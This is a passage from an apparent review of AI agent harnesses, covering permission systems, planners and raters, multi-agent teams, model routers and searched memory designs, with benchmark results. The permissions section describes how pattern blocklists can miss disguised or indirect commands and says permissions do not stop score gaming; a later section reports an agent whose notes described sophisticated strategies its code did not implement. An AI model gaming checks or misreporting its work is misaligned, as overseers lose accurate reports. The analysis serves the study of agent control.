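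Mini-SWE-agent's five-task lead over Claude Code could easily be luck. Even if it had solved everything Claude Code solved and five tasks more, one agent would win all five by chance one time in sixteen. The lead over Hermes is harder to judge, because Hermes's successes in the four task categories add up to 51, the same as Claude Code's total, while its overall score implies 53. Mini-SWE-agent also beat Claude Code with each of the other three models tested in both, by between 0.7 and 5.1 percentage points. All four comparisons used the same tasks, so they are not independent, but together they make it less likely that Claude Code's additional components helped here.

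Wang and colleagues suggest that elaborate harnesses distract strong models. They did not test this by removing components one at a time, and many components are of little use on their benchmark. Nearly all the tasks take under ten minutes, so an agent seldom needs to condense a long history or resume after a crash. Specialised tools may also reduce the number of steps. In the two sets of runs for which the paper gives averages, Hermes took 8.4 and 9.0 steps per task, while mini-SWE-agent took 15.4 and 15.9. Fewer steps can mean less waiting, although a step in one harness may do more work than a step in another.

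Comparisons across models don't reliably show whether components matter less as models improve, because the benchmarks and sets of harnesses differ. The five harnesses with GPT-4o differed by 15 percentage points, and the two with Claude Opus 4.5 by less than one. On AARRI-Bench, however, the gap between the best and worst harness grew from two points with a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, to six with Claude Opus 4.7. To find out whether a given component helps, researchers need to add it to a fixed agent in a controlled test, as they have done with planners.

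### Recovery, cost limits and records

Besides user interfaces, much of the extra code in the large harnesses serves purposes that a benchmark score doesn't measure. Barbaste and colleagues include safety and extensibility among these purposes. Someone who lets an agent work on a real project may care more about avoiding lasting damage from a bad run than about raising the success rate by a point.

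Some components handle failures. OpenCode saves a snapshot of the project at each step in a hidden version-control repository, so a user can return both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. Gemini CLI stops an agent that makes the same tool call five times in a row. When a model's reply reaches the length limit, its last command may be incomplete but still look valid, so Pi runs none of the commands in that reply. mini-SWE-agent has no snapshots, so a file it deletes by mistake can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere.

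Whether a coding agent has cost controls does not depend on its size. The tiny mini-SWE-agent has them, and Mistral Vibe can cap the price of a session. Pi's developers deliberately left out a cap on turns and an automatic cost cut-off, but Pi does calculate how much money each turn wastes by not reusing text that the model provider has already processed.

The same is true of records. OpenHands writes every event to a permanent log, which lets a user replay a session or branch from an earlier point. Pi keeps a complete history even when the user abandons one line of work for another. Hermes is among the largest of the eleven, with about 642,000 lines, yet it has no audit log protected against later changes. The plain message list in mini-SWE-agent is a better record than the size of the harness would suggest. A buyer who needs a particular safeguard therefore has to check for it and cannot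 infer it from a harness's size.

### Permissions as a means of control

Permissions are the clearest way added components can make an agent more controllable. They determine which actions the harness carries out, blocks or refers to a person. Codex has the most elaborate permission system, with four layers.

1. Written rules allow or forbid commands that begin in a certain way, or require approval for them. A rule can include examples, such as a command it should match and one it shouldn't, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule.
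2. Hooks, which are small programs supplied by the user, can block an action before it happens.
3. When a command would need a person's approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews it. If Guardian takes too long or returns an unreadable verdict, Codex treats the answer as a refusal.
4. The operating system confines the command to certain folders and can cut off its network access.

These layers differ in how much they depend on guessing what a command will do. A rule that blocks `rm` can miss a Python script that deletes the same file. To catch such cases, Hermes undoes common disguises, such as a command split up by quotation marks, before comparing the command with 47 dangerous patterns. It also blocks twelve patterns even when the user has switched off all other approvals. A list of patterns can still miss something new, but the operating system restricts the process itself,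 so its restrictions hold however the model phrases the command.

Even a ban of this kind, such as a read-only test directory, can disrupt other behaviour. If the test suite saves temporary files in that directory, the agent can no longer run the tests. The ban also does not prevent other kinds of score gaming, because permissions restrict what an agent can do to its environment but do not ensure that it solves the problem honestly.

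A harness can also require behaviour, though this is harder. When Hermes's model changes code and then reports that it has finished, the harness looks for fresh evidence that the model checked the change, and sends it back to work if there is none. This ensures only that the model ran some check, which may have been a poor one.

Large systems do not always have the strongest controls. Hermes relies on outside environments such as containers for isolation, and it skips its check for dangerous commands inside them unless they have access to the user's own files. OpenCode allows most actions within the project by default and asks the user about exceptions, such as reading files that may contain passwords. Pi runs its built-in tools with all the user's permissions. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This concern is reasonable,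 but users who want protection have to install it themselves.

### Does readable code make an agent predictable?

A person can find the permission system in Codex's code, name its layers and explain what each is for. This knowledge is more useful for predicting the agent's behaviour when a part acts directly than when it works through a model. A step limit of 50 means the run will end by step 50. Guardian is just as visible in the code, but a model produces its verdict, so a reader can tell when a review will happen but not what it will decide.

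Text written for the model can also be wrong about the program. According to OpenCode's description of its edit tool, an edit will fail if the model has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that performs this check. The description may still change behaviour, because it will probably lead the model to read the file before editing. To predict what the agent will do, a person has to know both what the code does and how the model responds to a false statement about it.

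Some coding agents use prompts that are not fixed in their code. Codex now takes its prompts from a catalogue that OpenAI can update from its servers, so OpenAI can change the agent's instructions without releasing a new version of the program. Codex includes a bundled copy of the catalogue as a fallback, and its source still contains old prompt files that the program no longer uses. Mistral Vibe uses an experiment service to choose between variants of its prompt, so two people with the same version may have agents with different instructions.

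Such changes can affect important behaviour. In April 2026, every prompt in the study that mentioned git, the standard version-control program, told the agent not to commit changes (save them to the project's history) unless the user asked. By July, Mistral Vibe's prompt explained how to commit, and the prompts for the newest Codex models no longer mentioned committing. A user who relied on the old instruction would have needed to notice the change, whereas a permission rule blocking `git commit` would have stayed in force until somebody edited it.

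Even with fixed instructions and a short, readable harness, much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model. In one AARRI-Bench task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose fabricated results all end in the same decimal digits. Wang and colleagues report that only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the pattern. The same model missed it in Hermes and in mini-SWE-agent. Something in Claude Code's prompt or tools may have led the model to look more closely at the numbers, or it may have been luck. Reading the three harnesses would not show which explanation is right. A tester would have to repeat the task many times in each harness, then move the suspected prompt or tool to another harness and check whether the model notices the pattern there.

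## Planners, raters and routers added to a model

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled test of planners and raters, using the same models and tasks with every harness. Starace preregistered the test, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. The tasks were 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

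### Three harnesses on GAIA

Suppose a question asks which town on an attached list has the oldest university. Each of the three harnesses would approach it differently.

- **Reason-and-act loop (ReAct).** A single agent alternates between thinking and acting, much as mini-SWE-agent does. It might open the list and start searching at once.
- **Planner-actor-rater.** A planner, which has no tools, writes a short list of steps. An actor follows them with tools and submits an answer. A rater accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason, and after a rejection the planner revises the plan.
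- **Planner-then-executor.** A planner without tools writes one detailed plan, and an executor carries it out from a fresh prompt. Nobody reviews the answer or revises the plan.

The same model is used for every role, so adding a planner means adding another call to it with different instructions. Starace ran each harness with five models, with reasoning modes switched off, and gave every combination three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

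Most of the errors occurred because Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. This ended 314 attempts by Claude models, all in the two harnesses with planners. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2 without those attempts.

| Model | Reason-and-act loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
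| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap between harnesses is 28 percentage points, for Opus. It shrinks to 14 points if the interrupted attempts count as wrong answers. The true figure probably lies between the two. The fault tended to interrupt attempts that had become long enough for the software to drop old material from the context, and those attempts may have involved harder questions than average.

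The first of Starace's four predictions was that the choice of harness would shift at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more. It held because Haiku answered 46% of those questions correctly in the loop and 23% with the planner-then-executor design. A plausible reason is that Haiku writes poor plans and cannot revise them in this design, but the experiment did not test that.

Starace also predicted that the planner-actor-rater design would beat the plain loop at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it clearly beat the loop for the three Claude models, by 19 to 28 points, but the gains of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be chance. Starace's prediction that planning would help most on questions with attached documents failed. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported it, and that result disappeared once Starace removed the interrupted attempts.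 The test was weak, though, because only 16 questions had documents attached, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in the plain loop.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

The most important prediction was that stronger models would show smaller gaps between harnesses. If so, engineers could expect planners and raters to become unnecessary as models improved. At Level 1 the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest Claude model depended on the harness at least as much as the weakest. Starace concludes that the prediction failed.

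But the loop differed from the other two harnesses in its tools as well as its structure. Its agent operated a web browser page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus is between the loop and a harness with a planner, so the search tool could account for much of it.

The two harnesses with planners shared the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. At Level 2 their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The Claude models fit the original prediction here. Gemini fits it less well, since it scored 11 points higher with the planner-then-executor design. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. The experiment shows that a strong model can still do much worse in an unsuitable harness, but it leaves open whether the way work is divided into roles matters less for strong models.

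Switching off the reasoning modes may also have favoured the planners. A model that reasons at length before acting can write its own plan, so a separate planner might add less.

At Level 2, the harnesses with planners were faster and made fewer tool calls than the loop. The loop averaged 22 calls and 151 seconds per attempt, the planner-actor-rater design 8.8 calls and 115 seconds, and the planner-then-executor design 6.4 calls and 93 seconds. The browser may again be partly responsible, because reading a website page by page takes more calls than a search. When a tool call failed during a run, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the loop, 57% with a rater and 51% with a fixed plan. The rater may catch some mistakes, but the fixed plan did nearly as well without one.

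The cost per correct answer depended on the combination of model and harness. At Level 2, Gemini with the planner-then-executor design was the most accurate and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater design was the most expensive, at $1.20, or $0.97 without the interrupted attempts. In the loop at Level 1, Sonnet, the cheaper model, cost more per correct answer than Opus ($0.44 versus $0.24) because it used more tokens and got fewer questions right.

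### When a team does better than one agent

In Starace's harnesses, the roles take turns on one task. A team can also divide a task among several agents that work at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out subtasks and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

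Every design had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, so a team that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the task. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three of the five designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
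| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, but only by about three points. The results for the software and command-line benchmarks are rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

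The records of individual runs suggest why finance and crafting had such different results. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, and none needs the others' results until the end. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts the item. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs needed no separate agent. This agrees with Bryson's rule that parts needing constant coordination belong inside one agent.

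Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold: once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. They derive it from a regression in which, leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the contribution of team size is

(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × *N*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate and *N* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

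This threshold is much less exact than it looks. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. There are also exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams gained slightly on Workbench, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, while centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The full regression picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but those came from the same six benchmarks. For a new kind of task, whether the work divides into separate parts is probably a better guide than the 45% figure.

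### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the run records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did, however. The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret, because they had no coordination failures under the study's own classification. In the regression, error amplification by itself did not help to predict success.

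A single agent left out information it needed in 16% to 25% of cases and independent teams in 24%, compared with 8% for centralised teams, where the orchestrator could detect what was missing. Self-contradictions followed a similar pattern. But coordination also caused errors, such as two agents misreading each other's messages, at rates of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules. Hybrid teams also took 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for centralised teams and 7 for a single agent. A reviewer between the workers and the final answer therefore seems useful when there are several workers, but adding more channels of communication can cancel the benefit.

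### Routing between a small and a large model

Planners and teams add model calls to a task, whereas engineers usually add a router to save money. In an invented example, 70% of tasks are easy and 30% are hard. A small model costs 1 unit per task and is right on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A large model costs 10 units per task and is right on 95% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones.

The large model alone scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5% at a cost of 10, and the small model alone scores 72% at a cost of 1. A perfect router sends every easy task to the small model and every hard task to the large one. It scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87%, at an average cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. This is 3.5 percentage points lower than the large model's score, at 63% less cost.

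A router that sends a fifth of the easy tasks and a fifth of the hard tasks to the wrong model scores 84.7% at an average cost of 4.42. It is still worth having, because choosing at random between the models at the same average cost would score only 79%. Sending hard tasks to the small model saves 0.54 but lowers the score by 3 points, whereas sending easy tasks to the large model adds 1.26 to the average cost and slightly raises the score. A designer who cares about accuracy should therefore have the router choose the large model when a task's difficulty is unclear.

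Real routers must estimate difficulty from the text of the request. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and compared each method with the best single model, the one with the highest average score. Most of the leading methods performed about equally well. Several recent ones, including the commercial router OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The best methods came close to a simple rule that assigns each dataset to the model that does best on it. They seem to have learned which models are good at mathematics or code, but little about individual questions.

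*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of 21 methods on five benchmarks. A method that looks up the most similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them was about as accurate as more elaborate routers. More training data, larger text encoders and further training together added an average of 1.24 percentage points.

Researchers often compare routers with an "oracle", a hypothetical router that, for each question, picks a model already known to have answered it correctly. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers score a few points above the best single model, and the oracle scores about twenty points above the best routers. Some of that gap reflects real differences between models that a better router could learn to predict. In Li and colleagues' test, two of the best routers picked a successful model less than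 25% of the time on questions that at most three of the candidate models could answer.

However, luck raises the oracle's score above what any router could achieve. In the invented example, if the two models make their mistakes independently, an oracle would score about 95%, compared with the perfect router's 87%, because it also picks the small model when that model happens to get a hard task right. The effect grows with the number of models. If twenty models each guessed at a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict which.

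*The Routing Plateau* suggests letting a model begin the task, then routing based on its partial answer or its confidence. This would give the router better evidence, but the user would have to pay for the first attempt. The Hayek machine instead decides which agent acts by holding an auction among them.

### Optional guidance and binding protocols

Engineers also add components to make an agent work in a particular way. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared optional and binding guidance of this kind in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* In their main task, an agent chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on those examples and reported its score, and the agent could then change its selection strategy, with ten rounds in each session. Random selection scored 31.9 on average, and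 training on the whole pool scored 37.1.

The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. On its own, it mostly made small adjustments, such as taking a few more examples from one source. The optional guidance was either a list of possible strategies or summaries of research papers. One binding protocol required the agent to state an evidence-backed observation and a hypothesis before each change. The other required it to choose a published method, explain why it applied and adapt it in code.

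| Guidance | Rounds that tried a new kind of strategy | Rounds based on evidence | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional: list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional: paper summaries | 38% | 70% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Binding: cite evidence | 34% | 91% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Binding: adapt a published method | 67% | 100% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

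With optional guidance, the agent considered more possibilities but still tended to carry out the easy ones. Kang and colleagues observe that it described sophisticated strategies in its notes, but the code it wrote changed quotas or filtered examples by length. The binding protocols changed what the agent did. In its best session under the second protocol, it selected examples that were difficult for the model, then removed the most difficult ones, which were likely to be faulty. The resulting score of 34.9 was higher than those of two published methods that used ten times as many examples.

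The binding protocols were better at producing the required behaviour than at producing good results. Requiring the agent to cite evidence made its changes better justified but lowered its average score by 0.8. Requiring it to adapt published methods barely raised the average, and session scores ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. The 100% in the table is less impressive than it seems, because the protocol required the agent to draw on the literature and any round that did so counted as based on evidence. Each protocol combined several requirements, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

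Both protocols were instructions in a prompt, which a model can ignore. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, moved one rule from the instructions into code. The agent, built on Codex, played ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The description of the games already included instructions for resetting a game after losing. Rodionov told the agent to leave resets alone and had a short script perform them. This closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the general-purpose agent and one designed for ARC-AGI-3, without giving the agent new information about the games.

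The specialised agent still did better with GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models Rodionov tested. This is further evidence that a capable model can benefit from procedures that people supply. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the experiments did not give the agents equal budgets and the agents that improved also used more tokens. Resetting a lost game is also unusually easy to code, because a program can detect that a game is over. It is harder for a program to check whether the evidence an agent cites supports the change it wants to make.

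## Agent memory designed by people and by search

Memory allows a closer comparison of the two ways of building agents because people have designed many versions of it and several projects have used search to design more. Each design must specify what to store, how much to condense it, which parts to retrieve and how to present them to the model.

Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, divide this work into four stages. Suppose a user tells an assistant on 10 March, "I adopted a dog last week", and asks in June when that was. The build stage turns the conversation history *H* into a stored memory *M*. The retrieve stage takes evidence *E* from the memory for the question *q*. The compose stage turns the evidence into a text *c*, and in the answer stage the model reads that text and the question and produces an answer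 *y*:

*M* = *B*(*H*), *E* = *R*(*M*, *q*), *c* = *K*(*q*, *E*), *y* = *G*(*q*, *c*).

A mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong. If the build stage condenses the conversation to "the user has a dog", no later stage can recover the date. If the compose stage passes on "last week" without the date of the conversation, the model can't work out which week that was.

### Recency, importance and relevance

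*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early agent memory designed by people. Each of the 25 characters in a simulated town has a memory stream, a list of plain-English observations such as "the refrigerator is empty". The full stream would not fit into the context of the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and summaries were too vague. When a character named Isabella was asked what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to an uninformative answer. With a few well-chosen memories instead, she mentioned the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

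The harness chooses memories by three scores.

- **Recency** falls by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is created. Cleaning the room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the current question or situation.

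The harness rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

Suppose somebody asks Isabella about her plans for Valentine's Day. Memory A, from this morning, is that the refrigerator is empty. Memory B, from last week, is that she decided to give a party. With invented scores in the order above, A gets 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and B gets 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.0, so B ranks higher. A would rank higher if recency had more than twice the weight of each of the other two scores. A person can check this arithmetic and see why a memory reached the prompt, but not why the model gave it that importance rating. Each retrieval also resets a memory's recency, which makes it easier to retrieve again.

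The model condenses its memories through "reflection". From time to time, it asks broad questions about recent events, retrieves relevant memories and writes its conclusions back into the stream. A wrong conclusion can then return to the prompt repeatedly, just as a real observation can.

### A structured notebook that did worse

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) found that a tidier memory did not work better in a game where two agents have to invent a code. In each round, both agents see the same four objects, such as a small red circle. Only the sender knows which one is the target, and it sends a three-letter message using an alphabet of three letters. The receiver guesses the target, and then both learn the right answer. Guessing at random succeeds 25% of the time.

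The two agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and played 200 rounds. They always saw their last 20 rounds, and Talebirad and colleagues varied what additional memory the agents had.

| Additional memory | Accuracy in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Public table of codes, compiled by the game software | 82.7% |
| None | 66.0% |
| Private notebook in free text, rewritten every round | 65.3% |
| Private list with ten slots, edited one slot at a time | 52.7% |
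| The same list plus a note for general rules | 46.0% |

The most structured private memory did worst. Old and conflicting entries piled up in the slots because nothing removed them. The extra note was meant for insights such as "the first letter means colour", but by round 30 it had stopped changing and held only reminders that repeated the agent's instructions.

Each design had three runs, so the order of the two slot-based memories may be due to chance. Structure itself was probably not the problem, since the public table is also highly structured. The game software updated the table by counting successful rounds, and both agents read the same version, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. The free notebook helped more when the code had 25 possible two-letter messages instead of 27 three-letter ones. With the two-letter code, agents reached 86.7% with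 the notebook and 74.7% without it.

### Three searches with different starting points

An engineer could fix the slot list by adding a rule for deleting old entries. A search might find such a rule or drop the list altogether. *MemEvolve* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) searches over memory modules, MAPE (Ding and colleagues) rewrites whole memory programs, and *MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) changes one small piece of a program at a time.

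| | MemEvolve | MAPE | MemCodex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A hand-designed memory | A program that stores nothing (cost-aware runs add one that passes on the whole history) | A hand-designed hierarchy of four layers |
| What a variant can change | Modules that encode, store, retrieve and manage memories | Everything except the answer stage | One method of one layer, or whether a layer is on |
| Objective | Success, cost and delay | Accuracy alone, or accuracy and cost | Accuracy without using more tokens |
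| Variants per search | 9 | 20 | 64 |
| Model that writes the variants | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 | The agent's own model |

How much a search can change in one step matters most when its seed is small. A search that starts with neither a memory store nor a retriever has to add both at once. MAPE can do this. MemCodex cannot, but its seed already contains a working version of every part.

### Evolved memories against human designs

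Zhang and colleagues tested each variant on 60 tasks from TaskCraft, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In each round, the search picked out the variants that no rival matched or beat on all three measures (success, cost and delay), then kept the most successful one. The most successful variant overall always belongs to that group, so cost and delay could only break ties.

They then ran the evolved memory, unchanged, on three other benchmarks. The agent's score rose from 69.1% without memory to 73.3% on GAIA, from 69% to 74% on xBench and from 71.2% to 74.7% on WebWalkerQA. Each gain amounts to five to seven questions, so any one of them could be luck, but the score rose on all three benchmarks. The best of seven human designs scored 69.7%, 71% and 73.5%. A version of the *Generative Agents* memory scored 66.7% on GAIA, below the agent with no memory. The evolved memory was also the slowest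 on GAIA, as the selection rule would lead one to expect, taking 693 seconds per task compared with 505 without memory.

The comparison did not match budgets, because the search had hundreds of scored attempts to adapt its memory to tasks of this kind, while the human designs were used unchanged. One of them, ExpeL, was made for much simpler tasks. However, the evolved memory also helped other models, raising Kimi K2 from 52.4% to 69.4% on WebWalkerQA and DeepSeek V3.2 from 69.4% to 72.4%.

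Ding and colleagues used two benchmarks of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In each of MAPE's 20 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 studies earlier programs and writes a new one, with a hypothesis about why it should do better. After the test, a second agent reads the failed answers and traces each to the stage that caused it. Every program that completes the test stays available as a parent, even if it scored poorly. The table shows accuracy on the evaluation questions and cost in dollars per 1,000 questions, with GPT-4.1 mini on LoCoMo and a small Qwen3 model on LongMemEval.

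| Memory | LoCoMo | Cost | LongMemEval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 80.9% | 12.54 | 59.8% | 22.27 |
| Plain retrieval by embeddings | 51.2% | 0.25 | 66.0% | 2.62 |
| Best of five human-designed systems | 80.8% | 5.46 | 59.5% | 26.59 |
| Evolved for accuracy | 87.9% | 7.21 | 77.0% | 52.84 |
| Evolved for accuracy and cost | 85.2% | 2.03 | 72.3% | 5.76 |

Even leaving aside the evolved programs, the human-designed systems did poorly against simple baselines. On LoCoMo, the best of them only matched a prompt containing the whole history, and on LongMemEval all five scored below plain retrieval.

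The search got no feedback from the evaluation questions, but Ding and colleagues used them to choose the final program from a shortlist, after rejecting by hand any that would scale badly. Choosing this way somewhat inflates the winners' scores. If a dozen shortlisted programs were equally good, picking the top scorer on LoCoMo's 1,307 questions would add perhaps one or two points, much less than the 7-point lead. The costs exclude the search itself, in which Claude Opus 4.8 could work for up to 45 minutes on each program.

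The programs kept part of their advantage on the benchmark they were not evolved on. Those evolved on LongMemEval scored 75.9% and 74.7% on LoCoMo with the Qwen3 model, compared with 70.0% for the best baseline. Those evolved on LoCoMo scored 65.5% and 64.3% on LongMemEval, better than the five human-designed systems but not plain retrieval.

### One small change at a time

Wang and Liu's experiment is the most informative about how to search because it holds the seed and the budget fixed. From bottom to top, their memory hierarchy stores raw conversation, summaries, a graph of dated facts, and reusable procedures. Retrieval starts at the top layer and moves down until there is enough evidence. Every summary, fact and procedure points to the exact lines it came from, so the model can read the original words.

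With Qwen3.5-27B, this hand-designed seed averaged 56.8% over four benchmarks. Choosing each method from a ready-made set raised the average to 58.3%, and rewriting one method at a time raised it to 60.8%. Results varied by less than a point between runs, so the advantage of writing new code over choosing ready-made methods is probably real. Rewriting a whole layer at a time reached only 57.2%, and rewriting all the layers at once reached 56.7%, no better than the seed.

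Large rewrites often broke the program. Of 64 variants with a rewritten layer, 41 failed the basic validity checks, compared with 9 of 64 variants with a single rewritten method. This may be due more to the model writing the code than to the size of the changes. The 27-billion-parameter model had to write each variant in one call, while MAPE's much stronger model worked for many turns and could repair its errors. Wang and Liu compared the two kinds of change only with the smaller model, so their result doesn't show whether large rewrites would do better with a stronger one.

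Small changes make credit assignment easier, since a better score can be traced to one method. To limit the effect of luck, Wang and Liu accept a variant only if it is at least as accurate as its parent and uses no more tokens. If it saves no tokens, its gain in accuracy must also be statistically significant. With this rule, 53% to 78% of the improvement during the search carried over to unseen questions, compared with 10% to 24% when they accepted every valid variant.

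The rule still accepts some variants that scored higher by chance, because a variant that saves a few tokens doesn't need a significant gain. On LoCoMo, the first accepted change added 3.3 points on the search questions, and later ones added between 0.2 and 1.3 points each while saving tokens. Of the total 5.8-point gain, 3.7 points survived.

Wang and Liu also ran earlier search methods with the same 64-variant budget. MemPro did best, at 55.2%, and MemEvolve reached 54.7%. The hand-designed seed already scored 1.6 points higher than MemPro, so people's work accounts for part of the final lead of 5.6 points. The evolved designs were fairly specific to their benchmarks, and on a new benchmark they achieved about a third of the gain that a search on that benchmark would have produced.

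### What the searches found

The three projects arrived at parts an engineer would recognise. MemEvolve's first winning variant stored experience at four levels of detail and used a model to filter out irrelevant memories. A later variant also saved reusable tools and periodically cleaned up its database. In MemCodex, the first accepted change on LoCoMo stopped an outdated summary from ending the search for evidence. A similar fault ruined the slot lists in the signalling game.

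All four of MAPE's selected programs keep the raw conversation and handle different kinds of questions differently. The one evolved for accuracy on LongMemEval also extracts short notes from each session. It then uses simple rules to sort questions into six types by their wording. For a question about time, it finds the relevant events, converts phrases such as "last week" into dates and does the date arithmetic in code. For a question such as "how many books have I bought?", it lists the items from each session, removes duplicates and counts them.

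Ding and colleagues removed the raw text and the sorting of questions, separately and together, so their interaction can be calculated. On LongMemEval, the full program scored 77.0%, removing either part lowered the score to about 70.6%, and removing both lowered it to 63.0%. The interaction is about −1 point, so the two parts help almost independently. On LoCoMo, the full program scored 75.9%, compared with 63.7% without the raw text, 71.5% without the sorting, and 63.1% without both, which gives an interaction of 3.8 points. Sorting the questions added 4.4 points when the raw text was available and less than one when it was not, presumably because date arithmetic is of little use if the notes have lost the dates.

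Moving the question-sorting part into the five human-designed systems improved all five on LongMemEval, by between 2.8 and 9.3 points. It helped least in Mem0, whose errors came mostly from missing evidence. This transfer was possible because people had fixed the boundaries between the stages before the search began, much as Bryson's approach would suggest.

### Adding cost to the objective

When accuracy was the only objective, MAPE kept adding operations. In the LongMemEval search, step 13 added note extraction from every session, which made the program about six times as expensive and accounts for about 92% of the final program's serving cost. The cost-aware search instead produced a program that uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by matching keywords, and makes no model calls while building the memory. This program was 4.8 points less accurate and cost about one-ninth as much.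 It resembles the plain text search that developers of coding agents chose by hand.

But a design that is cheap for one workload can be expensive for another. Each LongMemEval history comes with a single question, so writing notes is rarely worth the expense. In LoCoMo, that expense is spread over about 160 questions per conversation. When Ding and colleagues moved the two LongMemEval programs to LoCoMo, the one evolved for accuracy alone became the cheaper, at $1.94 per 1,000 questions compared with $3.05 for the other, and was slightly more accurate. The cost-aware LoCoMo program cost $69.17 on LongMemEval. The search had minimised cost for its own benchmark, so an engineer who wants a cheap memory would have to search with a realistic number of questions per conversation.

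### Reading and controlling an evolved memory

People can read these programs and describe them in a paragraph, which is more than Clune expected of an AI-generating algorithm. But language models wrote the code in a style learned from people, within stages or methods that people had named. MAPE also prompted the model to look for ideas in published research. Familiar parts in the programs are therefore only weak evidence that search and human design independently arrive at similar solutions.

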